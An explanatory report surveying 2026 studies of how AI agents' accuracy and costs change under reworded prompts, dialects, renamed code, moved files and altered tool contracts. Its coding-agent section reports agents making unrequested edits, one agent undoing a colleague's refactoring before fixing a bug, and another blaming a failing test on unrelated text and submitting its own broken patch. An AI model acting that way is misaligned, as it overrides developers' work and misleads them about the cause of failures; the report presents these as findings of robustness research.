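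The study covered Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English. Each lowered accuracy on EnronQA by 2.6 to 3.9 points. Results on the agent benchmarks were mixed, from no change to a loss of 14.7 points for Indian English on ToolTalk. These figures describe a worst case, because the software that produced the versions applied the grammatical features of each variety as densely as it could. Companies with customers in those countries still have a reason to test on those customers' real messages.

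#### When the model reads the request correctly

Rewording a request can also cause errors in the software around the model. Wordy requests lowered scores on EnronQA by about 26 points when the assistant found emails with a conventional keyword search, because the extra words pushed the right email out of the top five results. With a search method that learns which words matter, scores fell by about 3 points.

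*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a similar fault in a scaffold that tracked which steps of a job were complete. The scaffold used the text of each request to match it to a step. Paraphrased requests were sometimes matched to the wrong step, and the scaffold then sent the agent a directive stating that the work was already done or blocked. The agent followed the directive and skipped a step it still had to complete. The model interpreted the same paraphrase correctly when the directive was removed. Testing the model alone would therefore miss this fault, so tests have to run paraphrases through the complete agent.

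#### Tests that found little effect

Casual wording had no significant effect on any of the three email benchmarks. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that typos and paraphrases, in requests and in tool descriptions, reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about tools reduced accuracy by roughly 40%, and errors during a tool call reduced it by roughly 30%. The 21 models tested were mostly small. Each task was a single request that needed one correct tool call, so the results can't show whether an agent stops halfway through a longer job.

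Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, in which rephrased requests and altered sets of tools lowered scores by 13% to 19%. Many of the errors were mismatches in the values the model passed to a tool, so part of the disagreement may come from how strictly a grader compares values. If the grader's correct answer is "New York", it may reject "NYC" even if the real service accepts both.

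Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on IT support work: summarising cases and chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details into a form. Customer-service agents commonly do these tasks, but the models had no tools to call. The team first sent each unchanged prompt twice to measure ordinary variation, then made one kind of edit at a time.

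Their score starts at 100 and falls by the percentage of answers that an edit changes in both content and quality. If an edit changes the content of half the answers, and 30% of those also differ in quality, the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3), or 85 out of 100. Identical prompts scored 94.3 on average. Edits to spelling, punctuation, tone and phrasing lowered the score to 85.5, the smallest drop of any group. GPT-5.2, the best model in the test, went only from 93.3 to 90.7. The score measures how often an edit makes a noticeable difference, not accuracy, so it also falls when an edited prompt produces a better answer. Consistency matters to a company that wants two customers with the same problem to get the same answer.

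### A clause that stopped tool calls

The wording of an instruction can determine whether a model uses a tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave models questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, along with programs that could answer them or help answer them. Each question had five wordings.

Qwen3-8B received five wordings of a question about how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule contains. For four of them, it called the counting tool and answered correctly. The fifth put the molecule before the question, and Qwen3-8B began counting the atoms in prose, reached its output limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong.

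All five multiple-choice wordings asked for a letter, in slightly different terms. One said "Reply with a single letter" and another "Respond with only the option letter". Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs under the second of these, and in at least 61% under each of the other four. The researchers then replaced the clause about the form of the answer with one sentence that was the same in every wording. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest call rates across the five wordings, in percentage points.

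| Model | Graphs: original → clause replaced | Molecules: original → clause replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99 → 0 | 97 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 → 9 | 22 → 8 |
| Phi-4 | 34 → 31 | 27 → 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 → 21 | 43 → 35 |

The clause "only the option letter" explains all of the change in tool-call rate for Qwen2.5-72B and most of it for Llama-3.1-8B. These models may have taken the clause to rule out a tool call, which in this test was itself a line of text. The clause mattered much less for Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, whose call rates also depended on the rest of the wording and on the description of the tools. No single wording was the worst for every model, so a team can't assume that a prompt that worked with one model is safe for another.

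#### How this reverses a comparison

If a model calls a tool in a share $c$ of its runs, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = a_0 + c\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

where $a_1$ is its accuracy in runs with a call and $a_0$ its accuracy in runs without one. On the molecule questions, models were right in 97% to 100% of the runs in which they called a tool, so their scores depended almost entirely on $c$. Suppose a model scores 98% with a call and 45% without. If it calls the tool in 95% of runs, its accuracy is about 95%. If another wording lowers the call rate to 60%, its accuracy drops to about 77%. A rival that scores 88% under both wordings is worse in one comparison and better in the other, although neither model has changed.

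Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted a reversal when one model led another by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed it by more than 5 under another. With tools, this happened in 4 of 15 pairs of models on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics, but it never happened without tools. When the researchers put the tool's result directly into the prompt, no model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions varied by more than 6 points across wordings. The models used the result reliably when they had it but did not reliably call the tool to get it.

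Model rankings can also reverse in tests without tools. *perturber* (2026), which describes software for generating reworded test questions, cites a study in which a single edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

The models in the tool-call study were small or old, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the least stable one belongs to a previous generation. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more changed their call rate by at most 8 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions. The interface also affected stability. When three of the models called tools through their built-in format instead of plain text, they made a tool call in every run of the molecule task, whatever the wording. But on the table task, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate still ranged from 28% to 90% with the built-in format.

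The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to current frontier models. However, GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer model, also stopped calling tools in some of the formally worded email tasks. A team comparing two models for an agent should record how often each calls its tools under several wordings, as well as how often each succeeds.

### Close variants of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested the newest models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions within a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. Each model answered every question six times.

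The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The gap was wider for lower-ranked models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on whole families.

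A stricter requirement always produces a lower score, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time ($0.978^{16}$). It did so for 92.4% of families because it tended to fail the same questions every time. Its chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row was 97.5%, almost the same as for a single try. Repeating a question would have revealed almost no weaknesses that the first try missed, but asking a close variant sometimes revealed one.

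The variants were about as hard as the original questions. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

The models answered single questions, without the tools or series of steps found in agent workflows. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the results apply more directly to agents that read screenshots than to those that read text. On families without images, the top nine models scored 83% to 97%. Some variants changed the correct answer, so they were more than paraphrases. The test included only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

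One of the rarer errors, found in 8% of wrong answers, was answering the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepting a false premise, instead of reading the detail that had changed. An agent could make the same mistake with written instructions, such as a refund policy that resembles most others but differs in one condition.

### Edited system prompts

Moving text within a prompt can matter as much as rewording it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski moved the tool description, unchanged, from the user's message to the system prompt. For each of the three models tested, this changed the rate of tool calls by 24 to 51 percentage points under at least one wording, and whether the rate rose or fell depended on the model. In the molecule tests, Qwen3-8B began to call a tool in every run, while the gap between Llama-3.1-8B's best and worst wordings grew from 22 points to 52.

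Bogavelli and colleagues found that moving sections of a prompt lowered their score by 18.0 points on average, twice as much as editing the text. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 lost about 2 points, while GPT OSS 120B varied so much between repeats that its average of 73 means little. Reordering a template may be harmless for a strong model, but a team that switches to a cheaper model should repeat the test.

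An edit that seems to change only the tone can also change the task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents in simulated public offices with budget proposals, staffing tables and other files to work on. Under open-ended system prompts such as "Do what you want", agents produced a document or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs. They produced something in 86.0% of runs when told to write a short summary of the files.

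The researchers then tried "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", which sounds like an ordinary request to a colleague. Across the nine models they could compare directly, the share of runs that produced output rose only from 17% to 19%. In about a third of these runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. The study shows that a prompt can direct an agent to the right material without giving it a task. It doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because these prompts don't all mean the same thing, and most of the ten models were small or about a year old. Even with the explicit instruction, half of the agents never opened the main files they were supposed to summarise.

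### Rewritten skills

Teams often shorten their agents' skills to save money, and many use a language model to do it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, tested this on 40 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies a human-written skill with each task. They ran ten combinations of skill version and agent model three times on each task, 1,200 runs in total. The agent models were GPT-5.4-mini (small) and GPT-5.5 (large).

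| What the agent received | Average length (tokens) | Success, small model | Success, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0 | 26.7% | not tested |
| Original skill | 4,550 | 42.5% | 64.2% |
| Some of the original sentences, chosen by a program | 3,566 | 44.2% | not tested |
| Rewrite in plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | not tested |
| Rewrite under structured headings | 2,981 | 29.2% | 55.8% |

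On the small model, the original skill raised success by about 16 points over having no skill, but the structured rewrite raised it by only 2.5 points.

The evidence suggests that this was more than chance but is not conclusive. On the small model, the 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap, at 30.8% to 54.2% for the original and 17.5% to 41.7% for the rewrite. The paired comparison is more precise and shows a drop of 13.3 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 22.5. But this was one of eight comparisons, and after Xu and Wu corrected for this, the p-value was 0.080, above the usual limit of 0.05. On the large model, the rewrite succeeded in 10 fewer runs out of 120. The intervals overlap there too, and the study reports no task-by-task test of the difference.

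The experiment also does not isolate the effect of wording. The rewriting model first reduced each skill to a list of short instructions, and a script then arranged them as plain text or under headings. The result was about a third shorter than the original and may have lost details that the agent needed. For example, a refund skill might say to refund the original card unless it has expired, and in that case to offer a bank transfer. A summary that kept only "refund to the original card" would still read well, but the agent would not know to offer a transfer when the card had expired.

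Length alone is probably not the main cause, because the plain-text rewrite was shorter than the structured one and did better. The headings may have lowered the score, since both rewrites contained the same instructions and the structured one scored 8.3 points lower, but the interval around that difference includes zero. The version that kept original sentences matched the original skill, though it also kept more of the text.

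The rewrites did not save money either. On the small model, the average task cost $0.0062 with the original skill and $0.0075 with the structured rewrite. The skill is a small part of what an agent reads, and the provider discounted the 95% of input that repeated between calls. A team with a working skill therefore has little to gain from having a model condense it, and should run a paired test before using a condensed version.

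## Renamed variables and moved files

A coding agent relies on the names and locations of code as well as on written instructions. Developers often rename variables, move functions to other files, and split folders that have grown too large. If they update every reference, the program behaves as before and its tests still pass, but the text the agent reads has changed.

### How a coding agent finds the right code

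A typical task starts with an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent has to find which files to change, out of perhaps thousands. Anthropic describes a typical run of an agent with only two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. In 12 steps, the agent looked through the repository's folders, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code and reran the script to check the fix.

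To find the place to edit, an agent usually searches for words from the issue, such as a function name or an error message, and opens the files that match. It also uses file and folder names as clues. The search is often short. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RepoMirage* that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it resolved, and at most three in 88.0%.

This works well while the words in the issue match the words in the code. Suppose the shop's software counts the 30-day refund period from dispatch instead of delivery, and an issue reports that `is_refundable` rejects valid claims. The original code is:

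```python
class Order:
    def is_refundable(self, today):
        elapsed = (today - self.dispatch_date).days
        return elapsed <= 30

class Invoice:
    def total(self):
        return self.price + self.tax
```

An equivalent version is:

```python
class Order:
    def is_refundable(self, today):
        qhvmz = (today - self.dispatch_date).days
        return 30 >= qhvmz

class Invoice:
    def total(self):
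        return self.price + self.tax

    def is_refundable(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:
            pass
```

The second version has a random variable name, a reversed comparison and a new method that does nothing. Customers get the same answers as before, including the wrong ones. But a search for `is_refundable` now returns two definitions, and an agent that opens `Invoice` first may put its fix in a method that the program never calls. If the issue also mentions `elapsed`, a search for that word returns nothing. An agent can find the right method by checking which code calls each one, but it has to realise that it needs to check, and checking takes extra steps.

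### Random rewrites of whole repositories

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested how often such changes matter. They took 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real issues with tests that check each fix. They ran each of four models in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode offers 13 tools and can pass parts of the job to subagents. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each issue 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten versions, for 17,280 runs in total.

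A program produced each version by picking three of 14 transformations at random. It always rewrote the files that the correct fix changes and a random share of the others. The transformations targeted about 7% of source lines in a typical version.

| Type of change | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Rearranged logic (7) | Swap the if and else branches; split an "and" condition; swap the sides of a comparison; swap the terms of a sum or product; add a double negation; rewrite a for loop; unroll a while loop |
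| Altered names and text (2) | Rename local variables; split a piece of quoted text in two |
| Code with no effect (3) | Add a condition that is always true; add error handling that passes every error on; add a block that never runs |
| Decoys (2) | Add an unused piece of text or an empty method containing a term from the issue |

Even small edits can change a program's behaviour. In Python, `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers but not for text, and some programs inspect their own variable names as they run. The transformation software therefore skips any place where it can't establish that a change is safe. To check the transformations, the team applied each one separately at every eligible place in three large projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same outcome as before. The team also ran each issue's own tests on every version before giving it to an agent. These checks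 make it unlikely that broken code explains the results, though tests can't prove that two programs are equivalent.

#### Small average losses, large losses on a few tasks

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the fall was statistically significant in six. The average fall across all 16 was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 6.7, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The significance tests account for run-to-run variation on these 54 issues but not for the choice of issues, so another set could give a different average.

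The effect also varied widely between issues. Three issues account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point average loss, having dropped by an average of nearly 40 points each, while one issue's success rate rose by 55 points with MiniMax M2.5 in OpenCode. Results for single issues are uncertain even with 20 runs per version. Only 14 of the 432 single-issue comparisons were statistically significant, and chance could produce that many.

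The model that lost the least in one scaffold could lose the most in the other. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest loss of the four models, and 5.2 in OpenCode, the largest. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost 6.7 points in mini-SWE-agent but lost less than the other three models in OpenCode. Some of these changes in ranking are probably noise, since most of the losses were not statistically significant. Even so, a team can't assume that a model's robustness in one scaffold will carry over to another.

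Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is more robust than OpenCode, because its average loss was smaller on both benchmarks. The evidence from SWE-bench Verified is weak. The average losses there were 1.25 points in mini-SWE-agent and 1.65 in OpenCode, but the order reverses without Qwen, as the other three models lost about 1.6 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. The gap on SWE-bench Pro, 1.88 against 3.65 points, is more convincing.

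Only two models swapped places in the ranking by success rate, and they had started 0.2 points apart. An ordinary leaderboard can therefore still show which model resolves the most issues, but not how far each model's success rate falls when the code changes.

#### Higher costs

Even when agents resolved an issue, they often used more tokens and took more steps on rewritten code. Token use rose by up to 23.0% and the number of steps by up to 9.9%. Token use rose in all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified, but only with OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro. Most of the agents read more text per step. Several transformations add code, so part of the increase may come from longer files rather than confusion.

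Counting steps alone can miss an increase in cost. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus in mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps in the rewritten repositories, but it wrote twice as much per step and its costs rose by 4%.

#### What went wrong

The researchers read 20 runs closely. They chose many of these runs because something unusual had happened, so the sample shows types of failure but not how often they occur.

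In one run, Opus searched a library catalogue's code for a word from the issue, and several planted strings containing that word misled it. In another, Kimi K2.5 blamed a failing unit test on a log message that a transformation had split in two. The actual cause was its own incorrect edit, which it submitted without trying to repair. In a third, Opus spent time working out needlessly complicated conditions and "fixed" several in its patch. Unrequested edits like these make a patch larger and more likely to break something.

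MiniMax M2.5 saw in the commit history, the record of past changes to the code, that the strange code had arrived in the latest commit, so it restored the earlier version before making its fix. Agents did this so often in early trials that the team limited how many files could contain decoys. In a real project, an agent that undid a colleague's refactoring would be at fault even if it fixed the bug. Tests might not reveal the undone refactoring, because the program behaves the same with or without it.

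### How much of the loss comes from renaming

The study of random rewrites can't isolate the effect of renaming, because the versions that included it, about a fifth of the total, also included two other transformations. Mahmud and colleagues describe a test of one transformation at a time but did not run it. They also renamed only local variables, which exist inside a single function, replacing the names with synonyms or random letters. They did not rename functions, parameters or imported code. An issue is more likely to mention a function than a local variable, so renaming functions could do more harm.

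Two other studies changed one thing at a time, but they tested single model calls instead of agents. The model received a short piece of Java code and had to return a corrected version without searching a repository or running tests.

*HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) tested five small models trained to repair programs. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli, 2026) tested five models on revising code in response to a reviewer's comment. The table shows the range of losses across the five models in each study, as a share of their original success.

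| Study | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and Yang | Rename one local variable | 50% to 57% |
| Rabbi and Yang | Rename a method | 3% to 8% |
| Rabbi and Yang | Rename a parameter | From a 6% loss to a 5% gain |
| Pirouzkhah and colleagues | Replace variable names with random letters | 8% to 17% |
| Pirouzkhah and colleagues | Shuffle the existing variable names | 13% to 20% |
| Pirouzkhah and colleagues | Swap the if and else branches | 20% to 45% |

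The first row is hard to interpret. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on naming patterns learned in training. If so, renaming a parameter should also hurt performance, but it made almost no difference, even though the same method generated the new names in both cases. The models are also far weaker than current ones. Even the best repaired only about a quarter of the original programs in the local-variable test.

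The code-revision losses are probably too high. Pirouzkhah and colleagues counted a revision as correct only if it matched the developer's version exactly, so a valid fix written differently counted as a failure. The table also covers only code that all five models had originally revised correctly, which means they started at 100% and any random failure afterwards counted as a loss. The newest model tested was DeepSeek V3.

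Comparisons within the study are more useful. Swapping the branches did more damage than either kind of renaming in all five models, and for four of the five, shuffled names did more damage than random letters. That makes sense, because shuffled names give the model false information rather than none. The odds of an exact match were about half as high when the change was inside the lines under review as when it came before them.

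The clearest evidence on how renaming affects current agents comes from *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to find known defects by reading code, without building or running the program. Renaming lowered the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, from 63.3% to 30.0%. The sample was small, apparently ten tasks with three runs each. A language model chose the new names, and some were misleading, so ordinary renaming that makes names clearer should do less harm.

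Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent's result could change between neighbouring versions of a real project. In one case, a developer tidied up the code and left two related function calls in separate files. The agent found a defect in the version before this change but missed it in the version after.

#### Why tools can help or hurt

An agent that can search and run tests can recover from a confusing name by looking up where the program defines a variable, following the calls to a function, and trying another fix when a test fails. Rahman and colleagues found that this kind of feedback lets software agents recover from most first mistakes. Feedback may also explain why losses were small in the study of random rewrites but large when Zhu and colleagues did not let agents run the code.

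Tools also create more ways to fail. In a single-call test, the model is given the right code, but an agent must first find it among thousands of files. Decoys elsewhere in the repository can therefore mislead only a system that searches. Kimi made its mistake with the log message by running a test and misreading the result, which it could not have done without tools.

None of these studies gave the same model the same renamed code with and without tools, so they can't show which effect is larger. They also used different tasks, models and measures of success, so the 57% loss in the program-repair study can't be compared directly with the 6.7-point loss in the agent study.

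### Moved files

When developers move a file and update every reference in the code, the program still works, but old issues, error reports and documentation give the previous location. The model may also have learned the old layout of a well-known project during training.

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this. It studied written guides that help agents navigate a repository, and counted the tasks that an agent solved consistently only when it had an improved guide. Django, a web framework with a standard layout, had 9 such tasks, against about 14 expected from its share of the benchmark. Scikit-learn, whose layout is less predictable, had twice its expected number. The counts are small, but they suggest that agents need less help where the layout is familiar. Reorganising a familiar project could remove that advantage,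 and an agent never has it in a company's private code.

Controlled evidence on moved files themselves is thin. The closest test is RepoMirage, in which Li and colleagues made three changes to the repositories in SWE-bench Verified:

- They renamed the file that needed fixing and put a folder with its old name in its place. The folder passed requests on to the renamed file, so the program still worked. Nearby they added decoy files that looked similar but contained small errors.
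- They routed imports, the lines that load other code, through a chain of four extra files.
- They moved fixed values out of the code and into separate data files.

With all three changes, the average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. The agents opened 13.2 files per issue on average, up from 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative loss, from 75.2% to 63.2%. Each change alone also lowered success, but by less.

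In a more direct test of the renamed file, the team deleted the line that specified which file the folder should load and asked the agent to work out which candidate was the real one. The eight models succeeded in 28% of cases on average. GPT-5's success rate rose from 36% to 61% when the prompt described the general kinds of changes in the repository without identifying the right file. Much of the difficulty therefore came from not understanding the repository's layout.

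Both tests are harsher than an ordinary move, which leaves the reference intact and does not surround the file with faulty copies. But real repositories do contain abandoned copies and files with the same name. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) uses shared file names as one measure of how hard a repository is to navigate. A team planning a reorganisation can run its own paired test on the old and new layouts.

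#### Relative and absolute paths

An agent can also fail to find a file that nobody has moved. An absolute path, such as `/srv/shop/policies/refunds.md`, gives the full location from the top of the file system. A relative path, such as `policies/refunds.md`, starts from the working directory, the folder where the agent is running commands. If the agent moves from `/srv/shop` to `/srv/shop/reports`, the relative path now points to `/srv/shop/reports/policies/refunds.md`. That file probably doesn't exist, so the agent gets an error. If it does exist, perhaps as an old copy of the policy, the agent reads the wrong rules without any warning.

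In some products, a user can cause the same problem by switching folders during a conversation. According to Fabric's *Working Directory* documentation, the next tool call uses the new folder, but the conversation and earlier tool results stay the same. A relative path that the agent used earlier may now lead somewhere else.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes this kind of mistake in a coding agent the company built for SWE-bench. The model made errors with relative paths after the agent left the repository's root directory. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths and reports that the model then used it "flawlessly". As a similar safeguard, the editing tool returned an error unless the text to be replaced occurred exactly once in the file, so the agent could not silently edit the wrong copy.

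That account is now mainly of historical interest. It gives no error rates, and the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved only 49% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Newer models may make the mistake less often, but the more recent sources describe how products handle paths without measuring how often models get them wrong. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes the company's current product, Claude Code, as still based on the same two tools.

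Absolute paths can also cause problems. *Subagents should use project-local relative paths for repo operations* (jwilger, 2026), a bug report from May, describes agents whose absolute paths triggered unnecessary permission requests. Subagents then appeared to have stalled while the main agent waited for an answer. This is a single report, and jwilger suspects that a fault in the scaffold's permission checks may also have contributed.

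#### Hard-coded locations and outdated instructions

An absolute path still works when the working directory changes, but it breaks when the whole project moves. A script that contains `/home/anna/shop/policies/refunds.md` works on Anna's computer but fails on a colleague's. A path relative to the project's root folder still works after the move, provided the scaffold always converts it to the correct absolute path before calling a tool. Both kinds of path break if someone moves the policy file to another folder in the project without updating the script.

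Written instructions go out of date in the same way. Many projects keep a file called `AGENTS.md`, which lists where things are, how to run the tests and which rules coding agents should follow. If it still gives the old location of the refund policy, every new session starts with the wrong location. Teaching slides from UT Austin warn about this and recommend deleting obsolete notes.

A large repository can have several of these files, each covering one folder and everything inside it. The slides describe a search that starts in the current folder and continues up through its parent folders to the root of the repository. Moving code to another folder can therefore change which instructions an agent reads, even if nobody edits them.

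## Changed tools, APIs and screens

Agents depend on software that other companies run. A supplier can rename an argument, change what happens when a caller leaves one out, or redesign a web page without telling the teams whose agents use it. Some of these changes produce an error message that the agent can act on, but others make the agent fail without one.

### How an agent forms a tool call

Before the model chooses an action, the scaffold adds the contract of every available tool to its input. A shortened contract for the shop's refund tool might look like this:

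```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment method.",
  "parameters": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "amount":   {"type": "number", "required": true},
    "notify":   {"type": "boolean", "default": true}
  }
}
```

The model answers with a tool name and arguments:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 39.90}}
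```

The scaffold sends this text to the payment service. The model left out `notify`, so the service fills in its default, then carries out the refund and returns a result for the model to read. The call doesn't record which version of the contract the model saw, and the service applies its current rules even if they have changed since the model wrote the call.

| Change | Example | Does the agent get an error it can act on? |
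|---|---|---|
| Renamed parameter | `order_id` becomes `order_ref` | It needs none if the contract is up to date. Otherwise a strict service returns an error, while a lenient one ignores the old name and answers anyway |
| Stale example in a description | The parameter list has `order_ref`, but an example still shows `order_id` | As above, if the agent copies the example |
| Overlapping new tool | The shop adds `issue_store_credit` | Only if the call is invalid. A valid call to the wrong tool succeeds |
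| Changed default | Leaving out `notify` now means that the customer gets no email | No |
| Changed result format | The order record no longer has a `delivery_date` field | Usually not. The call succeeds and the field is missing |

A clear error about a renamed parameter may have little effect on how an agent's task ends. In Kraishan's fault-injection test, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and runs with a renamed-parameter error matched a fault-free run about as often. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. But the test was lenient, because each fault occurred only once and the old parameter name worked again on the next call, whereas after a real rename the agent has to find and use the new name.

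### Which contract changes do the most harm

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured the first three changes in the table. They use "interface drift" for changes to the text that describes a tool when the tool itself works as before, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Description drift adds outdated examples that mention old field names.
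- Schema drift renames parameters. A schema is the formal list of a tool's arguments.
- Candidate-set drift adds tools whose descriptions overlap with the right one.

They tested each kind separately on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, with 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH. In this benchmark, the model has to gather the details of a tool call from a conversation between several people.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
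|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Schema | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| Candidate set | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

Changing the descriptions led to four fewer tasks solved, and changing the schemas led to two fewer. These two drops could be due to chance, because the number of unchanged tasks solved also varied by three between rows. Adding one tool led to 14 fewer tasks solved, nearly as large a drop as with all three changes together.

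Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that teams should watch the growth of their tool catalogue more closely than small edits to descriptions or parameters. Their evidence is narrow, because all 300 tasks originally offered the model a single tool, so the added tool gave it a choice for the first time. A 21st tool may hardly affect an agent that already chooses among 20. In *PlanBench-XL*, which uses large catalogues, models could usually reject tools that only looked relevant but had more trouble with tools that returned plausible but wrong values.

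The renaming result also applies only when the contract contains the new name. It does not cover contracts that are wrong about what a tool does. In AgentPerturb, descriptions rewritten this way did more damage than missing tools.

The researchers designed these changes themselves, but they also checked 11 entries in the published changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched the description or schema changes, three resembled an added tool, and two were larger redesigns that the study doesn't cover.

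### Checking and repairing a call before it runs

The same study tested a repair layer that needs no retraining of the model. It works in three steps:

1. A validator, which is an ordinary program, checks the call against the current contract. It looks for a tool name, the required arguments and the right structure.
2. If the call has no tool name, the model sees the available tools again and has to pick one.
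3. If the call is still invalid, the model receives the conversation, a compact version of the contract, its own faulty call and a list of the errors. It gets one chance to rewrite the call. Where the model's provider allows it, the scaffold forces the model to use the tool it has already chosen, which is why the researchers call this constrained repair.

The repair layer was compared with two simpler methods on DICE-BENCH and on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The BFCL tasks had more severe changes, including three added tools.

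| Method | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None, after the changes | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Ask again with the same prompt | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Report an invalid call and list the tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Validation and constrained repair | 81.3% | 79.5% |

A second attempt alone therefore explains little of the gain. The model benefited from being told what was wrong with its call.

The repaired score on DICE-BENCH is higher than the score before any changes because the repair layer also fixed calls that the model already got wrong before the changes. The number of newly broken calls that the layer recovered is a better measure of robustness. In the main runs, it recovered 19 of 22 on DICE-BENCH and 33 of 45 on BFCL. The layer did not break any calls that had been correct.

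It could recover so many because 65 of those 67 broken calls were invalid or incomplete. A valid call to the wrong tool would have passed the validator, so the added tools seem to have disrupted how the model wrote its calls more than they led it to make valid calls to the wrong tool. The validator is less useful against a model's ordinary mistakes, because a call can be well-formed and still wrong, such as a refund for the wrong amount. Of all 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH after the changes, 22 passed validation.

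The repair layer used about 33% more tokens on DICE-BENCH and 47% more on BFCL. In a separate BFCL run, it added an average of about 3.5 seconds per task. Its benefit depended on the model. On BFCL, it raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama-4-Scout's only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because Llama-4-Scout often failed to supply a tool name even when asked again. The changes lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, an older but stronger model, by only 2.5 points, so there was little for the repair layer to recover. The study tested only single calls, so it doesn't show how many complete workflows the repair layer would keep from failing.

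### A default that reverses the meaning of a call

Validation can't detect a changed default, because the call remains valid. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, give an example from GitHub, which hosts code in repositories that can be public or private. GitHub publishes a server that lets agents use its service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. One of the tools creates a repository:

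```json
{"name": "create_repository", "arguments": {"name": "project-x"}}
```

The optional argument `private` is missing, so the server decides who can see the repository.

| Arguments in the call | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| `name` only | Public | Private |
| `name` and `private: true` | Private | Private |

Kim and Kang confirmed this by running the released versions with a local recorder, which captured the requests without creating real repositories.

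GitHub's change made the tool safer, because after a normal upgrade a call that omits the visibility argument creates a private repository. The danger arises when a call runs on an older version than the one whose contract the model was given. Suppose an agent receives the contract for version 1.4, which makes repositories private by default, and omits the argument. While the call waits for a person's approval, an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3 because of an unrelated fault. The call then publishes the company's code without an error, although the call and the approval were both correct under the version 1.4 contract.

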